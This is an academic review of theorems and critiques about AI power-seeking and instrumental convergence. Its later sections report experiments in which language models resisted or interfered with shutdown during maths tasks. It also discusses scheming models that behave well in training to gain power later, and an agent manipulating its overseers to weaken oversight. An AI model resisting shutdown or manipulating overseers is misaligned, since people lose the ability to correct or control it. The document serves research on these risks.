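It is harder to show that a learning algorithm is retargetable, because nobody can work out in advance which policy it will produce for each reward function. As an example, Turner and Tadepalli asked whether training on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge would produce an agent that leaves the first room of the game's temple. Rewards in the game are so rare that many algorithms learn very little.

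They began with an agent that maximises the reward for whatever is on the screen at step 1,000. Many more screens are possible if the agent leaves the room, because it can then be in other rooms with other scores and items. If leaving made 500 times as many screens possible as staying, it would be optimal for at least 500 times as many reward functions in every orbit.

The next example is a reinforcement learning agent whose reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets it holds at the end. The parameter is now a list of four numbers, one for each kind of item. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never gets past the first room, so no choice of numbers makes it train an agent that leaves.

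A better algorithm might explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key, and there is a sword further on. Suppose a key is worth 5, a sword is worth 2, and the algorithm trains an agent that stays for the key. If the values are swapped, it trains an agent that leaves for the sword. The algorithm is therefore retargetable with *n* equal to 1, meaning that at least as many arrangements of the values make the agent leave as make it stay. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores much more thoroughly, to be even more retargetable.

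This argument assumes that every item has a different positive value, that only the final items count, and that the algorithm trains an agent to fetch the more valuable of the items it can reach. The last assumption matters most. An algorithm that always trained the agent to fetch the key, whatever its value, would not be retargetable, no matter how many rooms the agent could explore.

Whether an agent tends to stay alive also depends on what the parameter assigns values to. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and only climbing down the ladder avoids death. An agent that values outcomes will tend to climb down, because staying alive makes more outcomes possible. An agent that values the moves themselves will tend to choose one of the other four and die. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second kind of agent less worrying but also less useful.

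Turner and Tadepalli argue that developers want algorithms they can direct at many different tasks, so better algorithms will be more retargetable. They conclude that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will tend to train agents that seek power in the real world. They describe part of this argument as speculative, including the idea that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals. Turner has noted that a system trained only to imitate people isn't retargetable in this way, since it has no reward function to rearrange.

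### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár hold the training reward fixed and consider which goals an agent might learn from it. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which everything the agent did in training was optimal.

They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level, the agent's behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin in a 2022 experiment, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

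Suppose a trained agent enters a situation unlike any in its training, where one action shuts it down. In Krakovna and Kramár's model, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return to some other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. Let V be the expected number of visits to one of those other states, with later visits discounted. If the discount rate γ is 0.9 and the agent reaches the state on the tenth step and stays there, V is 0.9⁹/(1 − 0.9), or about 3.9.

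If shutdown gives a reward of 5 and the lasting state gives 1 per visit, shutdown is worth 5 and staying on is worth about 3.9, so shutdown is better. If the two rewards are swapped, staying on is worth about 19.4 and shutdown is worth 1. The swap changes rewards only for states the agent never saw in training, so the new reward function fits the training just as well. The same swap works for every lasting state with V above 1. If there are *n* of these states, staying on is optimal for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals, apart from ties.

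The share can rise as the agent becomes more far-sighted. For example, a state that takes 30 steps to reach has a V of about 0.5 when γ is 0.9, which is too low to count. Raising γ to 0.99 increases its V to about 75, which is high enough.

The words "probable" and "predictive" come from the safety researcher Rohin Shah. A claim about an AI's objectives is probable if training is likely to produce those objectives, and predictive if it lets us forecast behaviour in new situations. Krakovna and Kramár's result is predictive because it concerns a choice about shutdown that the agent never faced in training. It is probable only if we assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set.

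This is a very strong assumption. The set doesn't restrict the rewards for unfamiliar states, so a goal picked at random would value them arbitrarily. In a level it had never seen, an agent with such a goal would have no particular reason to head for either the coin or the end. The real agent headed for the end, so it had carried over a pattern from training.

Krakovna and Kramár list this among the assumptions they would like later work to relax. They also assume that the agent learns a goal, that it is far-sighted, that rewards are never negative, and that it can't return to any familiar state. Ruling out negative rewards excludes agents like the robot that lost a point for every step it ran.

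### Small changes to the environment

In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Krakovna, Evan Ryan Gunter and Yevgeny Liokumovich study almost the opposite case, in which an agent that shuts down in one environment moves to a similar one. They model shutdown as reaching a set of safe states that the agent can never leave, and ask whether the agent will still reach them in the new environment.

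One of their results concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. They compare environments with a bisimulation metric, which measures how closely two MDPs match in their rewards and in how actions lead from state to state. Suppose that in one environment, every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal that doesn't "play dead" reaches a safe state in fewer than N + 1 steps on average.

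An agent plays dead if it enters a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. For example, a robot might switch itself off in a way that lets it start again later. The new environment can contain a state like this and still be almost identical to the old one, so a tiny change to the environment can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does.

The other result, proved by Gunter and colleagues, limits how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as the inputs become less like those in testing. It does not require a reward function, so it can apply to language models. In that case, the states are numerical representations of the model's input, the actions are the pieces of text it can produce, and the policy is the model itself.

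Both results start with an agent that is known to shut down, and neither provides a method for building one. Their definition of safety also allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, or to influence the people deciding whether to shut it down, as long as it eventually shuts down.

### Counting functions and counting parameters

Counting goals or reward functions can help predict what training will produce only with some assumption about which of them training favours. Researchers have debated this assumption mainly in discussions of scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because schemers outnumber non-schemers among the possible models that do well in training. He gave more weight to a looser version, in which the many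 ways of becoming a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously. He also noted that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so the argument requires a way to measure the size of regions of that space instead of a literal count.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They considered a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong, yet real networks learn to answer new problems correctly.

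This isn't because networks can't represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers trained networks to do well on the training data but no better than chance on other data. These networks had parameters close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5 per cent of the test data right.

Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. Krakovna and Kramár assume that a network has a goal separate from its behaviour, which Belrose and Pope also doubt.

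The safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but said his own arguments had always counted the ways of implementing them. Suppose a learner picks a 100-bit program at random from those that fit some points on a straight line. If describing the line takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs produce the line. If memorising the points and giving arbitrary values elsewhere takes 90 bits, only 2^10 programs implement each such function. Even if there are 2^50 of these functions, they have 2^60 programs in total, so the programs that produce the line outnumber them by about a million to one. Counting programs thus predicts that the learner will generalise, while counting functions predicts that it won't.

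For a neural network, the equivalent question is how much of the parameter space produces each behaviour. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that the probability of a network with random parameters computing a given function falls exponentially with the function's complexity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that a model with many parameters need not overfit if it is also biased towards simple solutions.

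Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the size of the region of parameter space around a trained network where networks behave similarly. This region shrank as a language model trained, as they expected for a model becoming more complex. They think networks generalise mainly because simple functions occupy more of parameter space and training tends to land in larger regions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that, in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can compute occupy disproportionately large regions, but it leaves open what this means for practical training methods.

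Hubinger thinks a counting argument for instrumental convergence can be valid if it counts algorithms. For shutdown, this would mean taking the networks that do well in training and comparing how much of the parameter space is occupied by those that later avoid shutdown and by those that later allow it. He and Turner agree that researchers don't yet understand the parameter space well enough to make this kind of argument.

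A bias towards simplicity could favour either group. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level, which is a simple goal but not the one its designers wanted. When researchers moved the coin in about 2 per cent of training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin, although many stranger goals also fitted its training. This result is evidence against treating all goals that fit the training as equally likely, but it doesn't show that the simplest goal will be safe.

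*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the more general point that counts of AI goals depend on how one describes the space of goals. It illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a random line is then drawn across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks its endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint at random.

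A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any description. The author replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker when the count is less closely based on how developers train systems.

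### Turner's reassessments

Turner has become a sharp critic of his own theorems. On 16 May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post explaining the 2021 paper. He called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning and might harm readers' intuitions. He wrote that his paper with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically.

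He went further in a March 2024 essay, writing that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers had led him to waste thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems. He also called himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he had written two papers on them, this time including the one with Tadepalli. He argued that the counting arguments for scheming provide essentially no evidence that models trained to predict text and then adjusted with human feedback will become schemers.

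Turner has not withdrawn any of the proofs. When he introduced the 2022 paper, he defended it as informative about agents that choose actions for their consequences, such as how many diamonds an action produces. He also said that, unlike the first paper, it had a chance of applying to realistic agents. His 2024 essay excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. He still worried, among other things, about people turning AI models into agents and telling them to carry out large projects.

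## From a tendency to a danger: what the power-seeking theorems do not show

Turner objected to his own theorems on the grounds that training does not produce the agents they describe. Several philosophers have argued that even if future AI systems were optimal agents, the theorems would still leave out much of what an argument for catastrophe needs.

### The claims a risk argument needs

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, starts from Joe Carlsmith's version of that argument, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

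1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

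Instrumental convergence supports the claim about power-seeking. It also supports the claim about alignment, because designers would struggle to find a useful goal that gives an agent no reason to want power.

Thorstad used his bank-robbery example to distinguish what would be useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* adds a claim about how far the agent will go in that pursuit. The table compares his three claims with the 2021 results of Turner and colleagues.

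| Claim | What it means | What the 2021 paper offers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals | POWER measures this kind of help |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of agents will probably pursue those things | For most reward functions, optimal agents keep options open and avoid shutdown, given certain symmetries |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity for good, if they succeed | A conjecture about gathering resources |

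Most people pursue money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks an agent would have to be badly misaligned to try to disempower humanity. A machine that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so much that achievable gains could outweigh that harm. Suppose an agent scores disempowering humanity at −1,000 and each factory it builds at 1. It has a reason to take over only if that would let it build more than a thousand extra factories.

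### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

Thorstad calls one of his objections premise shifting. The theorems most directly support the claim that an agent with catastrophic aims would resist shutdown. That claim matters as a reply to people who say we could simply switch such an agent off, but proponents of the argument still have to show that the agent would have catastrophic aims.

Thorstad considers two arguments from the theorems to the conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. One is that resources give an agent more options and leave people less able to take those options away. He replies that an agent may value its options, as people do, but not enough to cause a catastrophe for the sake of those options.

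The theorems also use "power" in a broad sense. POWER describes how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and an agent might improve its position to help people or save the whales. Thorstad (2024) adds in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that an agent that prefers shutdown to any other outcome can seek power in this sense by switching itself off.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, agents take resources from a region they care little about. Thorstad accepts that a result of this kind might establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But the conclusion then depends on how the agent weighs people against its other aims, and convergence adds little support for it.

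Turner and colleagues could accept most of this objection. It applies more strongly to people who cite the theorems as proof that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's next objection uses a map from the 2021 paper. An agent can enter a left-hand room or a right-hand room, or shut down, and it can't undo the choice. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay. To simplify the count, we can leave out the left-hand room and assume that the agent maximises average reward. Shutdown is then best in 2 of the 6 arrangements, as it was for the four-state robot.

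Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, and in each it does something trivial, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem now favours Dreamland at every discount rate. The table shows the count when every state has a different reward.

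| States in Dreamland | Places to stay in the right-hand room | Share of arrangements in which Dreamland is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 98 | 2 | 98% |

According to Thorstad, this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by offering Dreamland to every agent that won't shut down. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it means that the number of states doesn't matter, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown depended on that number. If all eight dream states must have the same reward, there are only three rewards to arrange, and Dreamland is again best in 2 of the 6 arrangements.

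Dreamland would be a poor safety measure for an agent that already has a goal. Enlarging Dreamland greatly changes how many reward functions favour entering it, but a robot that earns 1 for each cup of coffee and 0 in every dream state will stay out however many states it has.

### Who decides how many states shutdown is

Critics had already complained that the theorems depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. One critic, who writes as ofer, described a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, different histories never lead to the same state. The map of states becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, so every state has the same POWER, however different the student's real prospects are.

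Turner quotes this objection, which he says he used to agree with, in the post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (also titled *MDPs are not subjective*). He answers that an agent needs an interface with its environment. The designers decide what the agent observes, such as camera images or Pac-Man screens, and which actions it can send, such as numbers from 1 to 10 that control its motors. If each new observation depends only on the current observation and action, the interface and the dynamics of the environment determine the MDP.

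Someone could still suggest that the game-over screen in Pac-Man is secretly "5 googolplex" different terminal states. Turner replies that this is factually wrong about the interface. If it were true, he says, optimal policies would tend to die immediately, because dying would make so many outcomes available. By the same reasoning, he would have to accept that optimal policies tend to enter a Dreamland if designers built one whose states the reward function could distinguish.

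This answer settles the count for a particular agent, but the designers still choose the interface. If one team represents shutdown as a single signal and another also records the time and the reason, they would get different counts for machines that do the same job and switch off in the same way. Turner also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant to what happens next, which is rare outside games. He thinks the same point holds for POMDPs but doesn't develop it.

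### Actual values and rearranged values

Thorstad's remaining objection is that facts about rearranged values are "motivationally inert", meaning that we can infer little from them about how an agent with its own values will behave. He returns to the map with both rooms, where the agent can stay in the lower part of the left-hand room but not in the upper part, though it can keep moving between the two. The starting point and the doorways have a value of 0 in each of these examples.

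| | Shutdown | Left room, upper | Left room, lower | Right room, upper | Right room, lower | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Shut down |
| After one swap | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Go right |
| After another swap | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Go left |

Shutdown has strictly the highest average reward in 321 of the 1,680 arrangements of these eight values, or about 19 per cent. But the agent acts on the values it has, so it shuts down.

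A defender could say that "most" describes the agent's own uncertainty about its rewards. Thorstad answers that the agent's probabilities already include that uncertainty, so further rearrangements add nothing for it to consider. A more natural reading is that the agent is lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements.

Thorstad doubts this too. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping her is best in only 6 of the 24 arrangements of those values, and adding more crimes to the list would lower that share without making him any more likely to commit one. His upbringing did not shuffle his values at random, and he thinks that training a system that can learn about morality would not either, even if the training were imperfect.

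Part of his evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, a chatbot he describes as far from the best available. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The exchange shows that the model can recognise a bad way to pursue a badly stated goal, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real opportunities.

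Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how well designers can shape an agent's goals. Thorstad shows that the pessimists can't settle this question by counting rearrangements, but his example of the old lady doesn't show that the optimists are right.

### What random desires predict

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow grants the pessimists more. He supposes that Sia, a superintelligent agent, is perfectly rational and has random desires, and asks what we could then predict about Sia's choices.

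Sia's desires assign a number to every way the world might turn out. In Gallow's model, these numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are distributed symmetrically around it. Sia may also care about how an outcome comes about. If she loves calculating the digits of pi, she may not want to stop in order to use humanity's atoms for something else.

When Sia has only two options, Gallow can't predict which she will choose, because she is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more options, or makes a series of choices, he finds three biases.

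- Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. A gamble averages several random numbers, so its value is less likely to be extreme. Suppose she can choose either of two worlds for certain, or a coin toss between two others. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she picks each certain world about 35 per cent of the time and the coin toss about 30 per cent.
- She leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can choose between prizes *a* and *b* if she keeps them, but will certainly take *a* if she changes them. Keeping them gives her the better of two random numbers, while changing them gives her a single one. If all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.
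- She leans towards options that leave her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for nine others that arrive one at a time, she takes today's only if she likes it best, which happens one time in ten.

The preference for later choices resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow points out that it isn't a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so Gallow expects her to play, other things equal. In an online discussion, he added that plans with more choices also tend to leave more to chance, so the bias towards later choices can conflict with the bias against leaving things to chance. He didn't know which would be stronger in the case under discussion.

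It is also unclear whether Sia would gain options by getting rid of people. They might switch her off, which is a reason to remove them, but other agents also tend to force decisions on her, so a future without people may contain fewer choices. The result of an attempt to remove them would depend on how they responded, which leaves a lot to chance. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

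The least realistic part of this model is its assumption that how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes similar ones. An agent that wants paperclips values worlds by how many paperclips they contain, so extra metal will usually help it. Gallow accepts that critics could object to how he samples desires, but asks which distribution they would use instead. To answer him, they would have to assume something about what real systems will want. Thorstad similarly infers from the theorems that strong conclusions about power-seeking need substantive assumptions about agents and how people train them.

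Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) argues that Bostrom's case for the convergence thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. An action might promote a goal by making it more probable, or by fitting it in the right way. Sharadin concludes that neither account supports a dangerous form of convergence.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the claim that rational agents will preserve their goals. They argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, and that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't fail in this way because it no longer has the goal. Gallow's Sia leans towards keeping her desires because she judges the change beforehand, using the desires she has at the time. The two papers therefore partly answer different questions, since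 Gallow asks which choice Sia's present desires favour, while Southan, Ward and Semler ask whether dropping a goal is instrumentally irrational.

### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis contains some truth that doesn't depend on MDPs. His agents face decision trees and care only about the final outcome. An agent's position matters only for the lotteries it lets the agent bring about, each of which gives every outcome a probability. Like Turner and colleagues, he treats every rearrangement of an agent's utilities as equally likely. He also assumes that no assignment of utilities is ruled out and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

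He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Which of these holds depends on what "more power" means.

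| What the more powerful position offers | Weak | Strict | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and some extra ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| A range of lotteries that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every lottery the other offers once the outcomes are relabelled, and some extra ones | Yes | No | No |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction once the outcomes are relabelled | Yes | Yes | No |

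A living agent can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing, so staying alive adds lotteries without removing any. Extra money or computing power might do the same. Tarsney says that these examples are somewhat idealised and that real choices rarely fit his definitions, because most close off some possibilities while opening others.

He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a 3 in 12 chance and each of the others a 1 in 12 chance.

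| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from its one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at its one good outcome. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from the symmetry between outcomes.

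An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, an agent expects 0.3 if it does nothing, and a failed bid for absolute power would leave it with 0. The agent will make the bid if the chance of failure is below 70 per cent. An agent that already expects 0.95 will make the bid only if that chance is below 5 per cent.

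Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about superhuman agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It would predict less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power and seeking power carries great risks. This comes closer than the 2021 theorems to answering Thorstad's question about how far an agent would go, but only for agents in an unusually strong position.

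Even absolute power in Tarsney's sense needn't take anything from other people. If friends ordering pizza would all accept any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power must come at least partly at the expense of the others. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, but he says a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

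### An argument that needs no random goals

In *The Veto Variable*, a preprint from August 2026, Aaron Kingsley Clark of Eastern University tries to do without a distribution over goals. He considers an agent whose goal takes time to achieve, while people have the power to override it. The agent can expect to achieve

X\* − *v* × L

where X\* is what it would achieve if nobody intervened, *v* is the probability that someone does, and L is the expected loss if they do. If X\* is 100, *v* is 0.1 and L is 60, the agent expects 94. Halving *v* raises this to 97. The same holds for any goal of this kind, so Clark argues that Gallow's doubts about how to draw desires don't affect the result.

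Clark calls the result nearly analytic once its conditions hold, but the conditions are demanding. The goal must require the agent to keep running and must not include human welfare. The agent must also expect that an override would neither tell it anything about its goal nor correct its mistakes. If it expects overseers to catch its errors, L can be negative, and the agent gains from oversight, much as the robot does in the off-switch game. The argument does not cover Thornley's POST agents because their preferences are incomplete.

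The formula also gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. In this example, halving the chance of an override is worth 3 to the agent, so it won't try to manipulate its overseers if it would lose 4 by doing so. Clark accepts that knowing only the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. His result therefore supports the claim that less oversight would help such an agent, but whether the agent would try to reduce oversight depends on how much it would lose by trying.

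Clark's more original argument is that even an agent that correctly aims at human welfare might gain by making its overseers less willing to intervene, though it would have no reason to wipe out humanity. Suppose 1,000 people oversee a system that serves 8 billion, and everyone has an equal share of total welfare. If the agent's goal is simply the sum of everyone's welfare, and manipulation harms only the overseers, then even destroying all their welfare would reduce that sum by only one part in eight million.

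Clark describes several ways to close this gap. The goal could forbid manipulation outright, or it could count being governed through manipulated overseers as a loss to everyone. An agent that expected oversight to correct its mistakes would also have a reason not to weaken it.

In the extreme case Clark describes, people stay alive and well and keep an override they never use. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on what disempowerment means. Thorstad's 2024 paper cites Adam Bales, who distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: being under an AI's illegitimate power, losing the ability to build a flourishing life, and losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales argues that many forms of disempowerment would fall short of an existential catastrophe. The people in Clark's case would have lost their influence over civilisation's direction, but they might still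 be able to flourish.

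## How well the models describe real AI systems

The most capable AI agents of 2026 are language models that write text and use software tools. The table compares these agents with the assumptions behind the main theorems.

| Assumption | Where it matters | Language-model agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reward function | Power-seeking theorems, and assistance games with a fixed θ | Developers use rewards in training, but an agent at work follows written instructions, which can conflict or change |
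| Known states | 2021 power-seeking theorems | The agent sees messages, files and the output of its tools, and has to infer the rest |
| Optimal choices | 2021 power-seeking theorems | Training produces a policy that makes mistakes and may act differently when the same situation recurs |
| Explicit uncertainty about what people want | Assistance games and the off-switch game | The agent may ask questions, but developers don't give it a list of possible human utilities with probabilities |
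| A rational human | Basic off-switch theorem | People give unclear orders, and the agent may not know who sent them |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a typical training process. The company first trained the model on web text, other datasets and text from other models, then adjusted it to behave like an assistant with the values in a written constitution. Neither stage resembles solving an MDP or an assistance game, although AssistanceZero shows that an assistance game can be solved in Minecraft.

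The formal models have become more realistic in one respect, because some AI agents now make a long series of choices to complete a task. In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an AI model that formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Shutting down such an agent partway through could prevent it from finishing.

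If a trained agent resists shutdown, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

- **Goal-directed self-preservation.** The agent works out that it can't achieve its goal if it is off, as in the theorems.
- **Conflicting instructions.** People have told it both to finish and to stop, and it misjudges which order matters more.
- **Habits of task completion.** Training rewarded finishing so often that the agent carries on without weighing the alternatives.
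- **Imitation.** The agent continues a familiar kind of story, in which a machine fights for its survival.

### Early tests in games

In the 2017 gridworld test by Jan Leike and colleagues, A2C learned to take a detour to a button that prevented interruptions. Rainbow didn't, although it had the same map and rewards. A2C reinforced pressing the button because doing so led to more reward during training, and it didn't need to reason about its survival to learn this.

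*The Veto Variable* also cites POWERplay, a toolkit released in 2022 by Harris of Gladstone AI for measuring POWER in gridworlds, including some with several agents. It measures the opportunities an environment offers and doesn't predict what a trained agent will do with them.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues presented at ICML in 2023, measures how agents behave in 134 text adventure games, with labels for choices that involve deception, harm or gaining power. Agents that the researchers trained to maximise points tended to behave less ethically, and instructing language models to act morally reduced the harm. But the games' writers decided which choices earned points, so the results partly reflect the plots they wrote.

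### A maths task with a shutdown notice

The best-known test on language models comes from Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Their paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 under the title *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. Thirteen models solved maths problems in an isolated computer environment, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, they saw a notice that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down.

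According to Thorstad, the researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. ScienceAlert reported that 8 of the 13 models interfered with the shutdown at least once in 1,000 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed it unless the researchers told them not to.

A simple instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but Grok 4 needed a much stronger instruction.

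| Instruction about shutdown | Grok 4's rate of resistance |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Allow it | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over every other instruction | 2% |
| Allow it, with the instruction in the system prompt | 97% |

Most of the models resisted shutdown more when the researchers put the shutdown instruction in the system prompt, even though that prompt holds a developer's standing instructions and should carry more authority than a user's message. An agent that cared only about solving problems would have the same reason to avoid shutdown wherever the instruction appeared. The difference probably reflects how each model learned to interpret prompts during training.

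The differences between models are also a problem for explanations that rely only on the structure of the environment, as Turner's theorems do, because that structure was the same for all thirteen. The models may have learned to give different weights to obedience, but that explanation depends on what training did to each model, which the theorems take as given.

The Week's *AI models may be developing a 'survival drive'* describes two explanations Palisade considered for why the models disabled the shutdown. One is that they did it to finish their tasks, as their output often stated. The other is that they may have learned a preference for survival because it helps with many goals. Palisade's Petr Lebedev told ScienceAlert that reinforcement learning teaches models to get around obstacles, and that a person announcing a shutdown is another obstacle.

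Lebedev also gave a version of Russell's coffee argument, but used it to contrast completing a task with wanting to survive, a desire the theorists never assumed. It remains unclear whether the models reasoned that they had to stay on to complete their task, or had simply learned to overcome any obstacle.

Landymore reports in *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a "Survival Drive"* that models resisted shutdown more when researchers told them they would never run again. The researchers suggested that such dramatic wording might make a model think it was in a fictional situation, which would favour the explanation that it was imitating a machine that fears death. But the models also resisted when it was clear that only their computer environment would be turned off. An attempt to finish the task explains this better than imitation does.

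### DeepMind's case for unclear instructions

In the 2025 Google DeepMind analysis *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition of a close copy of Palisade's test.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
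| Clear statement that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it and it will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown order only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. DeepMind used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting even an attempt to submit answers early as non-compliance, so Gemini's 7 per cent compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs.

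Gemini's written reasoning also suggested a conflict between instructions. When it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, its reasoning also included doubts about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Without the advance instruction, the figure was 33 per cent.

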